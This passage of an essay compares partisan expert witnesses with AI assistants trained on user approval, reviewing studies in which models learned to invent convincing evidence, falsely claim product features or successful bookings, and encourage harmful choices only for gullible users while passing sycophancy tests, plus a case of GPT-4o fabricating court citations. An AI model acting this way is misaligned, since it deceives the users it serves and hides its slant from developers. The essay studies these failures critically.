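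Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
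|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Annotators' judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena users' votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the problems' difficulty can't explain the increase. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the reward was based on annotators' judgments, readers did worse than chance, misjudging 58.5% of the trained model's answers.

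To find out why, Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments and the arguments they had judged. The reading model had already invented evidence before this training, but evaluators sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. They found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with statistics that the researchers describe as fabricated. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also contradicted itself less and was better at picking fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

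Without counts, these examples can't show whether the trained model invented evidence more often or only more skilfully. It's also unclear that the model was taking anyone's side, since the evaluators had no stake in the questions and the model was defending its own choice. This fits the definition of advocacy-style fabrication, but it is more like an expert trying to win over a jury than one trying to please a client.

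### The missing passages

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, cast doubt on the whole experiment. Its review of the code found that the reading model had rarely seen enough of the passage to answer the question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut the model's input to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer in 86 to 88% of the examples.

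The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. The reading model therefore had no way to learn to be correct and could improve only its persuasiveness. In the original experiment, its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, roughly what guessing would give. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

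They then corrected the version that used the reward from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, reversing the original result. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So most of the improvement came from the full passages, though the other changes had already removed some of the original problem.

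Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 35% of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. But they had less evidence that these faults explained the programming result. Their corrected reading task also marked which quotations matched the passage word for word and told the reward model not to trust the others. That change alone would discourage invented quotations. The researchers measured accuracy, so we don't know how many invented quotations remained.

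Wen's team stood by their conclusion and replied that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real graders, who often have no time to check a long document. That point is reasonable, since nobody can read a passage that long carefully in three minutes, but it doesn't justify keeping the passage from the model that had to answer. An expert who had never seen the case file would have to bluff too, whoever was paying. The original paper also presented its training as standard and didn't mention either restriction.

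The tests on people still show that they accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training. The results support the narrower conclusion that rewarding approval can teach a model to give convincing but unfounded answers when it lacks the information to answer correctly and the grader can't check. Many users can't check either, such as a tenant who has never read her local housing law.

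### A shop assistant that tells customers what they hope to hear

In *Machine Bullshit*, the assistant sometimes gave a false answer even when it had been given the correct one. The models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. The reward came from a larger Llama model, which simulated a customer choosing between two conversations. No real users or annotators took part in the training.

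The assistant could see a table of features for three products, but the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues varied what the table contained about the cheapest product, because a cheap television with 8K would please the customer most. When the table didn't include the feature for that product, Llama 3 claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

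The earlier paper gives good reason to blame the reward. Each purchase scored –1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, and up to 1 if the product had it at a good price. Buying nothing scored 0. As Llama 2 was trained on the customer's immediate approval, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In another version, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation, and the score rose above zero. The assistant had misled customers because it was rewarded for approval they gave before they could find out the truth.

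The training seems to have changed what the assistant claimed more than what it could work out. Liang and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of their answers as a measure of belief. After training, the models' claims to customers depended much less on these beliefs, but the beliefs were not noticeably less accurate. McAuliff and Arter found a similar gap among experts on opposite sides, who rated a child's interview alike but planned different testimony about it.

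The assistant also slanted its answers in subtler ways. Paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, rose by 57.8%, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. An answer that included paltering reduced the customer's score by about 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, which made paltering the most harmful of the four forms. These figures are less reliable than those for false claims about a feature, because it is often debatable whether a true statement is misleading. A language model labelled the answers, and it matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

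This is the clearest evidence that rewarding approval can bias an assistant's factual claims as well as its opinions. It's less clear whether the shop assistant was serving the customer or the seller, because its false claims matched the customer's hopes but would also help sell the product. A test with a customer who wants a television without a microphone could separate these explanations. The assistant would be following the customer's wishes if it falsely denied that a television had a microphone, but it would have learned sales talk if it boasted about the microphone.

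Liang and colleagues also asked finished models political questions, with and without a left- or right-leaning statement before the question. In Llama 3.3, adding the statement raised the rate of paltering from 0% to 19% and the rate of empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. That looks more like taking the asker's side, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the model's training caused it.

### Writing for an audience

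El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for persuading people on someone else's behalf. Small Qwen and Llama models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people. The model wrote two versions of each text, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

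In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so a 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of the time. Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in election disinformation comes from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from different training methods.

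The increases in dishonesty are relative, and most started from low rates. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% under the second method, or about three more per 1,024 products. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still became more common on average, but election disinformation did not.

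A few of the inventions clearly helped the seller. One product description did not say what a watch case was made of, and the trained model advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material". It is less clear whether others favored a side. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A higher figure might make the post more gripping, or the model might have rounded it.

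Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. In this experiment, the task assigned the model a client, and the approval came from the audience, which in a trial would be the jury. The experiment shows that models can learn to mislead an audience on a client's behalf, though often only slightly more than they did before training. But in an ordinary conversation with an assistant, the user is both the client and the audience.

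### Different answers for different users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to running the test in which the landlord and the tenant ask about the same door, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The reward was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a simulated user, usually played by the same small Llama 3 model that they were training. They repeatedly trained the assistant toward its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

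In one setting, the user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users were considering something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences. Before the training, the assistant had behaved well in almost all of these situations.

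In the most relevant setting, users told the assistant, as they might tell a therapist, that they wanted to do something destructive. Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. Users in the first group had background information suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the assistant, and they gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the assistant learned to encourage them while advising everyone else sensibly.

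One pair of prompts differed only in the user's character, and the assistant's advice changed with it. When 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model scored no worse on ordinary sycophancy tests after training than before, so a developer could easily have thought it safe.

Williams and colleagues also had the assistant write out its reasoning before it answered. The assistant nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even if it had to misread the background information. They compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people build elaborate justifications for what they already want to believe. Experts hired by one side can likewise find respectable reasons in the case file for their client's view. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so this doesn't establish that the assistant had persuaded itself.

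The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told the simulated users how to react. In the smoking example, users who took the bad advice always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The results show what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real people give it. However, the 2% finding means that such feedback wouldn't have to be common to affect training, and the GPT-4o episode shows that ratings from real users can encourage flattery.

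The study also gives a reason to worry more about training on users' approval than on annotators'. An assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. But it can learn a lot about a user from the conversation and give each kind of user the slant they reward. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They doubt that Wen's experiment tells us much about ordinary training on annotators' ratings, but they accept that training on users' feedback has already caused problems in real products.

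### An expert's invented citations

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a retained expert and an AI assistant together produced false evidence for the side paying the expert. The plaintiffs were challenging a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake videos) intended to influence elections. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, retained Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies social media and AI. Hancock's declaration in support of the law cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration, writing that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court".

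Hancock explained the mistake in a later declaration, which the law firm Dechert (2024) summarises. He had written his points as a list and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. Where a point needed a source, he had typed "[cite]" to remind himself to add one. GPT-4o replaced these reminders with invented references, and Hancock did not notice when he edited the text.

Hancock's points already supported the state, so almost any reference that fitted them would have supported it too. The fact that both fake articles did so is therefore weak evidence of partisan invention. If the plaintiffs' expert had used GPT-4o in the same way, it might well have invented articles supporting the plaintiffs through ordinary guessing.

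The invented citations also didn't fill a gap in the evidence. Hancock stood by the points he had made, and according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), one of the references should have been to an article he had written himself. An assistant trying to help the state's case would have done better to cite the real article. And there is no sign that the client wanted fake sources. The attorney general said his office had known nothing about them, and the judge accepted this, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025).

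An expert can also make an assistant's random errors one-sided by checking them unevenly. Suppose an assistant invents 20 references, ten that support the expert's argument and ten that contradict it. The expert is likely to check the contradicting references more carefully, and might catch nine of them but only two of the supporting ones. The report would then contain eight invented references that help the client and one that hurts, although the assistant favoured neither side. Nobody knows whether this happened to Hancock, but because it can happen, fake citations in court documents aren't enough on their own to show that the software was biased.

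A later case in Washington State has the same limitation, although the party's own lawyer was involved. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) reports that the lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations. She said she hadn't understood how to use the tools, and the experts apparently hadn't checked the citations either. The lawyer had an obvious interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show whether the tools leaned toward her client.

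To test whether an assistant's inventions favour the user, the landlord and the tenant could each ask it many times for cases about scratches from pets, without saying what the cases should prove. Ordinary guessing would give both about the same mixture of invented cases, whereas partisan invention would favour whoever was asking. Running the test before and after approval training would show whether the training was responsible.

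None of these experiments made that comparison for invented sources. But Williams and colleagues showed that an assistant can learn to encourage one kind of user and caution another, and Liang and colleagues showed that it can learn to tell customers false facts they would like to be true. The third premise is therefore reasonably well supported for slanted advice and false reassurance, at least when the reward imitates users' approval. It is still a conjecture for evidence invented to support whichever side the user is on.

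## Who pays, who decides and who checks

In a lawsuit, the client pays for an expert's opinion, a judge or jury decides whether to believe it, and the other side looks for mistakes in it. When the tenant with the scratched door consults an assistant, she both asks the question and acts on the answer, and nobody else is there to check it. Some of these differences reduce the pressure toward partisanship, while others make partisanship harder to catch.

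### A client who is also the judge

A litigant can gain from slanted testimony, because a wrong verdict in the litigant's favour is still a win, but the tenant gains nothing from a slanted answer to her own question. If the assistant convinces her that scratches are ordinary wear, and she sues for the $600 and loses, she bears the cost. In this respect the assistant is better placed than a partisan expert, because its developer can serve the tenant's interests without slanting anything.

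Approval training rewards answers that people like when they read them, but a tenant who asks an assistant about her case may not learn that the answer was wrong until her hearing. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant won approval for purchases that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The tenant may also mistake the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion, whereas a litigant who hires a friendly expert knows that the expert is friendly.

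The lack of an opponent makes the problem worse. In court, the landlord's side would bring up the rule about pets. But the landlord doesn't know about the tenant's chat, so a one-sided answer can go unchallenged until the tenant has acted on it. Developers can create an opponent, for instance by having two models debate, but an ordinary chat has none.

The tenant has less power over the assistant than a client has over an expert. She may pay for a subscription, but the developer decides which answers to reward in training, and could reward answers that users dislike. So no single user can pay for the conclusion she wants. This protection is weaker if the developer needs to keep its customers, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to agreeable assistants.

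### Fees that depend on the result

Lawyers often work for a contingent fee, which is a share of what their client wins. The North Carolina State Bar's *2022 Formal Ethics Opinion 5* (2022) quotes the rule in most American states that paying an expert witness this way is improper. It makes an exception for an insurance adjuster who had been promised a percentage of the payout by a homeowner with hail damage. The adjuster could still testify as an expert because state law allows adjusters to charge that way. In Colorado, trial judges may decide for themselves whether to exclude expert testimony given for a forbidden contingent fee, according to LexVisio's *Contingency Fee Testimony Allowed, Colorado Supreme Court Rules*.

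English courts have relaxed their position on contingent fees for experts. The 2005 rules banned these fees, according to CMS's *New Guidance for Instructing Experts in Civil Claims*. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), they are only "strongly discouraged", though the courts will rarely consent to them.

The English guidance covers both fees that depend on who wins and fees that depend on what the expert says. Approval training is more like the second kind, which is probably more corrupting. An expert who is paid only if the client wins still has to worry about a judge who will hear the other side. In approval training, the reward depends directly on the answer, and the grader usually hears from nobody who disagrees with that answer.

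The comparison is weaker for annotator feedback, because an annotator has no stake in the tenant's deposit. Developers can also reward correct answers in mathematics, code and other areas where the answers are known, which works against partisanship. A court can't pay experts for being right, because nobody knows the right answer when payment is due. Developers face a similar problem with disputes about scratched doors, which seldom have a known answer.

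Banning contingent fees has not made experts neutral either. Murrie and Boccaccini's experts earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, yet the two sides' scores still differed by about three points. Removing approval from an assistant's reward might likewise leave some partisanship.

### A career and a training history

English courts can penalise an expert who gives bad evidence by reducing the expert's fee, excluding the report or, if the expert has misled the court, imposing a fine or prison sentence for contempt. Concern for reputation can also deter experts from giving bad evidence. *A Theory of Advocates* models a biased adviser who helps the same decision-maker with a series of decisions. The decision-maker learns a little more each time about how accurate the advice was, which reduces the adviser's incentive to distort it.

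But experts also have a reputation among the lawyers who hire them, and those lawyers may prefer someone helpful. The hint of future work in the staged consultation appealed to this. A finished model gets no future work for pleasing the tenant, and her opinion of the answer won't affect the model unless the developer uses her ratings in later training. Any slant the model has came from its training, and the risk of embarrassment in front of a judge can't restrain it.

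The developer does have a reputation to protect. OpenAI released an update that made its assistant flatter users, then withdrew it within days. But that flattery was unusually obvious, and a tenant who asks one question about housing law has little chance to learn how reliable the assistant is on the subject.

The effects of training an assistant are much easier to test than the effects of an expert's career, because developers can run controlled experiments. The English guidance suggests judging an expert's independence by asking whether they would give the same opinion if the other side had instructed them, and Judiciary NI (2024) repeats this test for Northern Ireland. An expert can't forget the client and write the report again for the other side, but a developer can run the test on an assistant thousands of times, because the landlord and the tenant can consult identical copies of the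 model.

This makes the problem easier to detect in assistants, if developers look for it. If they don't, the damage can spread further than a partisan expert's, because an expert affects only the cases they work on, while every copy of a partisan assistant has the same slant. A tenant can't get an independent second opinion by opening another chat with the same model.

### Advocates and advisers

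A defence lawyer's closing speech can properly leave out the strengths of the prosecution's case, because the lawyer is openly an advocate and the jury also hears from the prosecution. Partisanship is different in an adviser, because people rely on an adviser to tell them the truth even when they would rather not hear it.

Under English rules, expert witnesses have a duty to help the court that overrides their duty to whoever is paying them, and they must not promote the client's point of view or act as advocates. These rules don't apply to an "expert advisor", whom a party consults privately and doesn't intend to call as a witness. The expert advisor's advice is likely to remain confidential.

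The tenant's assistant is closer to a private adviser than to an expert witness, since it isn't giving evidence to a court. Partisanship is still a problem in that role, because an adviser who reports only the strengths of a case is of little use to a client deciding whether to sue. The tenant has good reason to want an assistant on her side, as long as it serves her interests rather than telling her what she hopes to hear.

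Assistants also work as advocates, often for the same person. If the tenant asks for a persuasive letter to her landlord, the assistant should put her case as strongly as the facts allow. The landlord will know whose letter it is and can answer it. The letter still should not contain invented rulings, just as lawyers may not make up evidence for their clients.

### Court rulings summarised for each side

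*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* tests how language models behave when explicitly given these roles. The researchers had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. Each model summarised every ruling as a judge, as a lawyer for each side, and with no role. Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each ruling, marked which items helped a particular side, and checked which items each summary included.

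Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes left out more of the facts than summaries for judges or those written when the prompt gave no role, but they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, about twice as many as its summaries with no role. The extra words were presumably argument, since the prompt asked for arguments that would help the client and replies to the other side's likely points.

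The evidence that the omissions favoured the client is weaker. In the summaries written in the defence lawyer role, the share of facts included was 1 or 4 percentage points higher for facts that helped the defendant than for facts that hurt the defendant, depending on which model did the checking. In the summaries with no role, the gap was larger, at nearly 5 points.

The expected pattern was clearer in the court's reasoning. Every kind of summary included more of the reasoning that hurt the defendant than of the reasoning that helped, by about 3 points in the defence lawyers' summaries, 5 in those with no role and 10 in the prosecutors'. These averages varied a lot depending on which models wrote and checked the summaries, and the pattern was less consistent in private disputes.

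People noticed the slant more than would be expected from the counts. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the rulings. They judged all of o1's summaries for the defence favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. Emphasis and wording may explain this, because a summary can include an awkward fact and still play it down.

The paper describes these results as motivated reasoning, but the lawyers' prompts asked for one-sided material, so the models were mostly following instructions, as an advocate should. The prosecutor's prompt, which reflects a legal duty in Switzerland, asked for both incriminating and exculpatory facts, and the facts in those summaries were close to balanced. The experiment therefore shows that models can adopt a role on request, but it can't show whether approval training makes them partisan when they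 aren't assigned one.

The researchers worry that assistants with a memory of past conversations will infer that a user is, for example, a defence lawyer, and start slanting summaries towards that user's side without being asked. They did not test this. If it happened, a lawyer who wanted a plain account of a ruling could get an advocate's version and mistake it for a neutral one.

### When advocacy turns into advice

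In a chat, a user can easily move from wanting an advocate to wanting an adviser. Suppose the tenant asks for the best argument that scratches are ordinary wear, and the assistant supplies one. She finds it convincing and asks, "So should I sue?" She now wants advice, and the assistant's own argument is part of the text it is responding to.

That argument could influence the assistant as well as the tenant. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments in a prompt can move a model's answers on controversial questions toward the side they support. The experiment did not test whether a model's own earlier answers in a legal dispute have this effect, but they easily could.

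English courts face a similar problem when a party's private adviser is asked to become an expert witness. Under the guidance, advisers should consider carefully whether they can accept the role. A human expert who has spent weeks on the client's case can't easily set it aside. There is a better remedy for AI assistants, because a product could send the tenant's new question to a separate copy of the model without the argument.

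A user can also ask for advocacy by accident. Someone who asks "Why can't my landlord charge for scratches?" has assumed that the landlord can't, and an assistant that takes the question literally will give only reasons on the tenant's side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes earlier research in which people searching the internet typed phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have given them a fuller picture. They neither noticed the bias in their searches nor corrected for it. An assistant should probably treat such questions as requests for advice, unless the user has said the answer is meant to persuade someone else.

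The opposite mistake is also possible. The tenant might ask for private advice and forward the reply to her landlord as an impartial opinion from an AI. This does no harm if the assistant would have told the landlord the same thing. But if it slanted the reply in her favor, the landlord would be reading partisan evidence that looked neutral, with no chance to question the assistant.

### Claims that nobody can check

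Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser with an interest in the decision. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, most of their models assume either that the adviser can withhold facts but not lie, or that the adviser can say anything without penalty.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what is now called *cheap talk*, which is advice that the listener can't verify and that affects the adviser only through the listener's response. Suppose the assistant knows what percentage of her deposit the tenant would recover in court, and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She wants an accurate estimate, but training has tilted the assistant toward pleasing her, so it does best when her estimate is 10 points too high.

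If she believed any figure the assistant gave, it would always add 10 points, so a tenant who understood this would not take the figure at face value. But she could believe a vaguer answer. Suppose the assistant tells her only whether the true figure is below or above 30%. She then estimates 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. If the true figure is exactly 30%, the assistant does best when she believes 40%, which is 25 points from both estimates, so it gains nothing by misleading her. For any other true figure, an honest answer brings her closer to the estimate that suits the assistant than a false one would.

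The larger the bias, the less precise the advice can be. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general condition for where the boundaries between ranges must fall. In this example, it allows at most two ranges when the bias is 10 points and at most seven when it is 1 point. At 25 points or more, no division into ranges works, and the tenant should ignore the assistant. She should also ignore an assistant that tells every user they are right, because its answer doesn't depend on the facts.

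These results assume that the adviser calculates its best move. A language model doesn't need to, because training makes highly rewarded answers more common whether or not the model plans. The results also assume, more doubtfully, that the tenant knows which way the assistant leans and by how much. Chung and Harbaugh tested how people react to an adviser known to favour one option, like a salesperson who earns a higher commission on one product. People discounted a recommendation for that option, but only partially. Users of an assistant have no comparable disclosure to help them judge its bias.

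### Five rulings about scratches

A reader can learn much more when the adviser can't lie. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision but offer facts that can be checked.

Suppose that five court rulings deal with scratches from pets, and two of them favour tenants. The tenant knows there are five rulings, but not how they came out. She thinks each is equally likely to favour tenants or landlords, so she expects 2.5 to help her.

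An assistant trained to please her, which can leave rulings out but not invent them, will cite only those two. A trusting reader would see that both rulings favour her and expect to win. A sceptical reader would reason that the assistant would have cited any other ruling that helped her, and correctly conclude that the other three favour landlords. Citing fewer rulings wouldn't improve her opinion of her case, because she would count every missing ruling against herself.

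If the assistant can also invent rulings, it will cite five in her favour however many of the real ones support her. The sceptic therefore learns nothing from the citations and still expects 2.5.

| Rulings that really favour tenants | Cited if the assistant can only omit | Sceptic's estimate | Cited if the assistant can also invent | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
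| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Scepticism therefore works against selective evidence but not against advocacy-style fabrication, which the tenant has to catch by checking the citations. If three of the five citations are fake, looking up one at random will expose a fake 60% of the time, and looking up two will expose at least one 90% of the time.

Evidence that people could falsify can still be informative if falsifying it is difficult. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, shows that a sufficiently sceptical reader can learn everything an adviser has found even if the adviser can misreport it to a limited degree. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how the person behaved. For example, an innocent driver can easily get a receipt from a distant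 petrol station, while a guilty one would have to forge it. A language model can write a fake citation as easily as a real one, so an unchecked citation proves very little.

The sceptic's method also depends on how much she knows. If she had no idea how many rulings existed, two citations could be two out of two or two out of twenty. The assistant may also not know about some rulings. If it has a 75% chance of knowing about each one, a ruling it doesn't cite has a one in five chance of being favourable, and a sceptic who sees two citations should estimate that 2.6 of the five rulings are favourable. If she assumed that every uncited ruling was unfavourable, she would be too pessimistic on average.

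Milgrom and Roberts make the same point more generally. A decision-maker who is well informed and understands everyone's motives may be able to rely on a single interested party. Without that knowledge, even competition between several parties is not generally enough, but it can help a great deal when their interests are sharply opposed. The landlord, for instance, would cite the three rulings the assistant left out, so even a trusting reader would know about all five.

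### Readers who are not sceptical enough

People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players who received these disclosures weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what it had meant. Users of AI assistants rarely get such feedback about what an answer left out.

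Batista and Griffiths prove that someone who reasons perfectly and has no bias will still become more and more confident without getting any closer to the truth if they wrongly believe that the examples they see weren't chosen to suit their opinion.

They then tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and between rounds the chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "add two each time" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't help them tell which is correct.

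When the sequences came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the researchers told the chatbot to choose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% found it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose sequences without that instruction, 5.9% found it, and these participants' confidence grew about as much as it did with a chatbot designed to agree.

Giving an example that fits the user's guess may be a natural way to play the game, so GPT-5.1's choices don't prove partisanship. Even when the chatbot chose sequences that contradicted the guess, only 14.1% of people found the rule, so the variety of the random list may have mattered as much as its neutrality. But the experiment shows that true examples can mislead people badly when something other than chance has selected them. The tenant who reads two genuine rulings in her favour could be misled in the same way.

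### Paying for partisans on purpose

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, offer an explanation for why courts rely on interested advisers despite the problems they may cause, based on the effort of finding evidence. They consider a decision-maker who can't see how hard an investigator works and can pay only according to the final decision.

Suppose a tribunal can award a deposit to the tenant or the landlord, or split it. It hires one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. The tribunal splits the deposit if she finds strong evidence for each side, because the two cancel out, but also if she does no work and finds nothing. Paying her for a split would therefore reward idleness. But if she were paid only when one side wins, then once she had evidence for one side, she would have a reason to stop looking or to hide evidence for the other.

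Hiring two investigators avoids this. One earns a fee if the tenant wins and the other if the landlord wins, so each has a reason to search hard for evidence supporting that side. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that also pay for the information itself, and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial investigators.

The argument depends on having an advocate for each side and someone else to decide between them. A partisan assistant in an ordinary chat has neither, so it has the drawbacks of advocacy without the benefit that justifies it. It may also search poorly, because an adviser who already shares the tenant's opinion has nothing to persuade her of and so has less reason to look for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds that advisers who disagree with the decision-maker have more reason to look for evidence, though also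 more reason to hide some of what they find.

The tenant can supply part of what is missing by opening a new chat and asking for the landlord's best case. She would then have arguments for both sides, although either set might still include a ruling that doesn't exist.

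## Court-appointed and blinded experts, and graders who do not know the user's view

Letting each side argue its case is one protection against partisan advice. A court can also consult an expert who works for neither side, and the law professor Christopher Robertson has proposed using experts who work for one side without knowing which. Developers have similar choices when they train an assistant, because they decide who grades its answers and what the grader can see.

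### Experts whom the judge appoints

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US federal judge appoint an expert even if neither party has asked for one. The judge can choose someone the parties agree on or someone else. Both sides receive the expert's findings, can question the expert under oath before the trial and again in court, and can still call their own experts. The drafters' notes in *Rule 706* mention lawyers who shop for experts and experts whose opinions are for sale.

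Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so just once. The figures are old, but Sidak (2013), who had served as a judge's expert on damages, still called the practice rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. Bankruptcy courts may be an exception, since *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* describes growing use there.

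Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought a court-appointed expert could help in some cases. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that few cases need such an extraordinary step. Thirty-nine mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which the lawyers choose the evidence, and 14 mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert. Another common problem was that judges often discover they need help only just before trial.

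Money is an obstacle too. In most civil cases the parties pay the court's expert in shares set by the judge, so a litigant who has already hired an expert must help pay for another who may hurt their case. If one party is too poor to pay, the expert may get the full fee only if that party wins and the other side has to cover it, which would give a supposedly neutral expert a stake in the result.

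A neutral expert can identify tests that could help settle a dispute, as well as give a third opinion. In one case, a judge had to decide whether a school for children with disabilities could be built on a site that might lie on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts for the two sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have resolved the question. The judge appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger.

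### One expert for both sides

English courts have a cheaper arrangement, the *single joint expert*. When two or more parties want expert evidence on the same issue, the court can direct them to share one expert. If they can't agree on whom to use, the court can choose from a list they supply. Each party can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the others, and all are normally liable for the fee. The expert owes each party the same duty and shouldn't meet one alone without the others' agreement.

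This makes the most sense when little money is at stake. If the tenant and her landlord each paid someone to inspect the scratched door, the two reports could cost more than the $600 they're arguing about.

A joint expert replaces two opinions with one, whereas an expert appointed under Rule 706 usually adds an opinion. If the joint expert holds an unusual view, perhaps nobody in court will know enough to point it out. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal decided that courts have discretion to allow a party its own expert if it has a reasonable objection to the joint report. The parties then lose much of the saving from sharing an expert.

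### When a neutral expert is wrong

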